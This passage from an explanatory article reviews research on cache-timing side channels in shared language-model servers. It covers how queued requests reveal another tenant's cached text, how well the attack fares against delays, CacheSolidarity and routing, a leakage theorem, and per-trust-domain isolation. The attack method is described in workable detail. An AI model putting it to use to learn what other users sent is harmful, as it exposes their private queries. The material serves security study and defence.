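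Random delays might add less overhead. Addagada tested them for comparison in a simulation where cache hits took 5 milliseconds and misses took 50. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds reduced one attack's success rate from 100% to 0.3%. A second attack still succeeded every time because its simulated version used cache membership directly rather than the size of the delay. Clearing the cache after each session instead reduced the second attack's success rate to 9.8%, but left the first at 19.5%.

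### Why hiding a fast response isn't enough

In *Where the Savings Go* (November 2026), Sun and Xiao showed that a cache hit also affects the requests waiting behind it. A language-model server works in steps, processing up to a fixed number of tokens in each. It usually takes new requests in order of arrival, and it starts each step as soon as the previous one ends. If part of a request is already in the cache, the server has less work and reaches the following requests sooner.

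Holding back a response that is ready early, so that it arrives at the usual time, doesn't hide use from other tenants, because the requests queued behind it are still served sooner.

On an otherwise idle server, a cache hit of 1,024 tokens made each of the 16 requests behind it finish 68 or 69 milliseconds earlier. A small saving can also have a larger effect if it lets a request fit into the current step instead of waiting for the next one. In a test arranged to produce this effect, a hit of only 16 tokens made seven of the eight requests behind it finish about 160 milliseconds earlier. Timing the requests behind the tested text gave an advantage of 0.987, compared with 0.07 for timing the text's own response.

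The attacker can therefore surround the text they want to check with short requests and observe which requests finish together. Sun and Xiao used between 20 and 176 requests per check on a busy server, all within the limits of a few ordinary accounts. The method counts steps, so general delays on the server have little effect on it. The main source of error is another tenant's request arriving in the same fraction of a second.

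Sun and Xiao tested the best case for delayed hits by assuming a perfect system that hid everything about the response to the tested text. The attacker still had an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 on an idle server, with both vLLM and SGLang. Random delays didn't help much either, because many requests shift by the same amount and the attacker can average out the noise. With Addagada's 20-millisecond noise, the advantage was at least 0.987 when the server ran at up to half its capacity. To reduce the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server, the provider would have to delay every response by an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds, depending on the test.

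The method also worked against CacheSolidarity, with an advantage of about 0.98 for the first reuse by another user. CacheSolidarity's flags created a second usage signal, because a flag left by the victim's request changes how much text a later request can reuse. Detecting the flags gave an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98. Sun and Xiao kept the protection on throughout, but CacheSolidarity's automatic switch could worsen the leak. It would tend to turn protection off on a busy server, where the response to the tested text reveals little but the requests behind it can still reveal a cache hit.

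### How well the attack works on busy servers

Sun and Xiao simulated other tenants with a public record of requests to Microsoft's Azure service in 2023. On one server running at up to half capacity, a single check had an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. An earlier version of the attack had reached only 0.50 to 0.94 for the shortest texts. Sun and Xiao corrected its design, then repeated the successful experiment with all settings fixed in advance.

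At three quarters of capacity, the advantage fell to between 0.66 and 0.98, mostly because the server had already deleted the victim's text to free memory. At 90% or more, the attacker's requests and the other traffic together overloaded the server.

The attack was generally weaker when several servers shared the work. The table shows the attacker's advantage when other tenants use a quarter or half of capacity.

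| How the router distributes requests | Text length (tokens) | Quarter of capacity | Half of capacity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two servers, best cache match | 1,024 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Two servers, best cache match | 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Four servers, best cache match | 1,024 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Four servers, best cache match | 4,096 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Two servers in rotation, one check | 1,024 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
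| Four servers in rotation, one check | 1,024 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Four servers in rotation, one check on each | 1,024 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

If the router looks for the best cache match, it sends the attacker's check to the server that holds the victim's text. If it instead rotates requests among servers, a single check often goes to the wrong one. Rotation is a poor defense, though, because honest customers' requests also go to the wrong server and lose the benefit of the cache.

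Sun and Xiao didn't test any commercial service, so it is unclear how well the attack would work on one. Providers may process more tokens per step, which makes short texts harder to detect. On a GPU with steps four times as large, the advantage for 1,024-token texts was at most 0.45. The attack also only checks whether somebody has used a known text, and the researchers didn't try to reconstruct an unknown one.

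### What a positive answer is worth

An attacker with a long list of documents needs a very low false-alarm rate. In the tests at up to half capacity, the attacker answered "cached" in 732 of 733 trials where the document was cached and in one of 782 where it was not. With so few trials, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.61% at 95% confidence.

At that cautious false-alarm rate, a positive answer is right at least 62% of the time if one candidate text in 100 is in the cache, and at least 14% of the time if one in 1,000 is. At the observed rate of one false alarm in 782, these figures would be about 89% and 44%. Even 14% is much better than the under 2% for Song and colleagues' document test.

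These results came from a direct connection to the server. When requests went through an encrypted web proxy, the false-alarm rate rose to between 2.5% and 2.9%. At that rate, if one in 1,000 tested texts were a true match, less than 4% of positive answers would be right.

An attacker with good background knowledge can shorten the list of candidates. Sun and Xiao tested this with a program that answers questions by retrieving relevant passages from a document collection. The collection held 48 Wikipedia articles, which the program divided into 429 passages. The attacker had four candidate passages, knew when the victim asked a question, and tried to work out which passage the program had ranked first.

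The attacker picked the right passage in 97% of cases on an idle server, 95% at a quarter of capacity and 85% at half. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. All the passages were public, but the choice of passage can reveal what a private question was about. The task would be harder for an attacker who didn't know when the victim asked, since a hit shows only that somebody used the passage recently.

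### Why any visible benefit is also a signal

Sun and Xiao also proved that no defence can let tenants benefit much from one another's text without creating a signal. The system's leakage, *ε*, is the upper limit on a tenant's advantage in telling whether one other account sent a particular text. This limit has to cover everything the tenant can observe, including response times, usage fields, bills and rejected requests.

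Now consider an honest tenant who sends a text that *k* other accounts have also sent. Replace the text in one of those accounts with something unique. By the definition of *ε*, this can change the probability of anything the tenant might observe by at most *ε*. Replacing it in all *k* accounts, one at a time, can change that probability by at most *kε*. After the last replacement, the tenant gains nothing from other people's copies because there are none left. The original benefit must therefore have been small. If response times vary over a range *R*, then

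average gain ≤ *R* × *k* × *ε*.

With a leakage of 0.01, five other accounts and a latency range of 300 milliseconds, a tenant gains at most 300 × 5 × 0.01 = 15 milliseconds on average. A hit of 4,096 tokens saved about 300 milliseconds on Sun and Xiao's hardware, so the tenant could keep at most a twentieth of that saving on average. A larger gain would let a curious tenant in the same position use the latency difference to detect the text with more than the permitted advantage.

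The limit is less restrictive for popular texts. With 100 other accounts, the limit reaches the full 300 milliseconds, so the theorem no longer rules out any of the benefit. But a provider can't safely share a text just because many accounts have sent it. An attacker could send it from many accounts to make it look popular, then watch for the victim's request.

The theorem applies to tenants who stay within the provider's rate limits and don't use the victim's account. It also assumes that other customers' activity doesn't reveal the text in some other way. For example, their replies must have fixed lengths, and the timing of their later requests can't depend on what the replies say. The leakage limit has to hold even when the server is otherwise idle, because an attacker can wait for a quiet period. How the provider uses account identities makes no difference.

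Sun and Xiao's theorems don't cover mixture-of-experts models, where processing time can depend on the text. The attack still worked on one such model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with an advantage of at least 0.948 at up to half capacity. It is an open question whether a provider could safely give the benefit only to very large customers, above the rate limits in the theorem.

### What it costs to leak nothing

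Under the formula, zero leakage means that tenants get no benefit from text that other accounts sent, but the provider can still save some computing work. Sun and Xiao describe a server that simulates when each response would be ready if every hit on another account's text were a miss. It skips the unnecessary work but releases each response at the simulated time. Tenants see the same response times as they would with separate caches, and the provider saves energy while the GPU is idle.

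Under their assumptions, this method leaks nothing on a single server. The server must release responses at exact times, a reply must not depend on which other requests the server processes alongside it, and the provider must have an upper limit on how long each step could take. The version of vLLM they used doesn't meet the second condition.

The provider doesn't know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken, so the server has to wait long enough to cover the uncertainty. It must do this in every step that might contain a hit, even if there isn't one. ORAM and network padding also require extra work or traffic whether or not there is anything to hide.

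The total padding therefore grows with time rather than with the number of hits. In Sun and Xiao's example, the server is fully occupied and every step might contain a hit. The pauses add up to the time saved by one 1,024-token hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds, depending on how accurately the provider can predict step times. For a 4,096-token hit, this takes 2 to 230 seconds. More hits give the provider more idle GPU time for the same padding, but the pauses still reduce how many requests the server can handle.

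Too little padding leaves a signal. In a small test of the calculations a model performs, the GPU ran faster after sitting idle, so skipping work changed the timing of later steps. The attacker's advantage was 0.98 with no margin of extra waiting time and still 0.55 with a 2% margin. A 5% margin removed the signal in the first run, but there was still some leakage at a nominal 5% when the test was repeated with different calibration.

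### Separate caches for people who trust one another

Sun and Xiao recommend a separate salt for each trust domain, a group of people who accept that they might learn about one another's use. A single account often covers too many people to be one trust domain. It may belong to a gateway that serves thousands of strangers, as in Fahey's tests of OpenRouter, or to a law firm whose teams must keep their cases separate. The provider sees only one account either way, so the gateway or law firm has to tell it which users belong to which domain.

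Some providers already limit who can share a prompt cache. Fireworks keeps a separate cache for each account on its shared servers, according to Fireworks' *Prompt caching*. On servers dedicated to one customer, all requests share a cache unless the customer supplies isolation keys. Tinfoil separates caches by combining the customer's identity with a secret that the application can set, according to Tinfoil's *Prompt caching*. Anthropic has moved its cache boundary from the organization to the workspace, a smaller unit within it, according to Pennas and colleagues.

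Smaller groups allow less reuse, and no way of disguising response times can give customers the lost benefit without some leakage. Sun and Xiao therefore suggest that providers who want to share text between trust domains make this an explicit option and state the loss of privacy.
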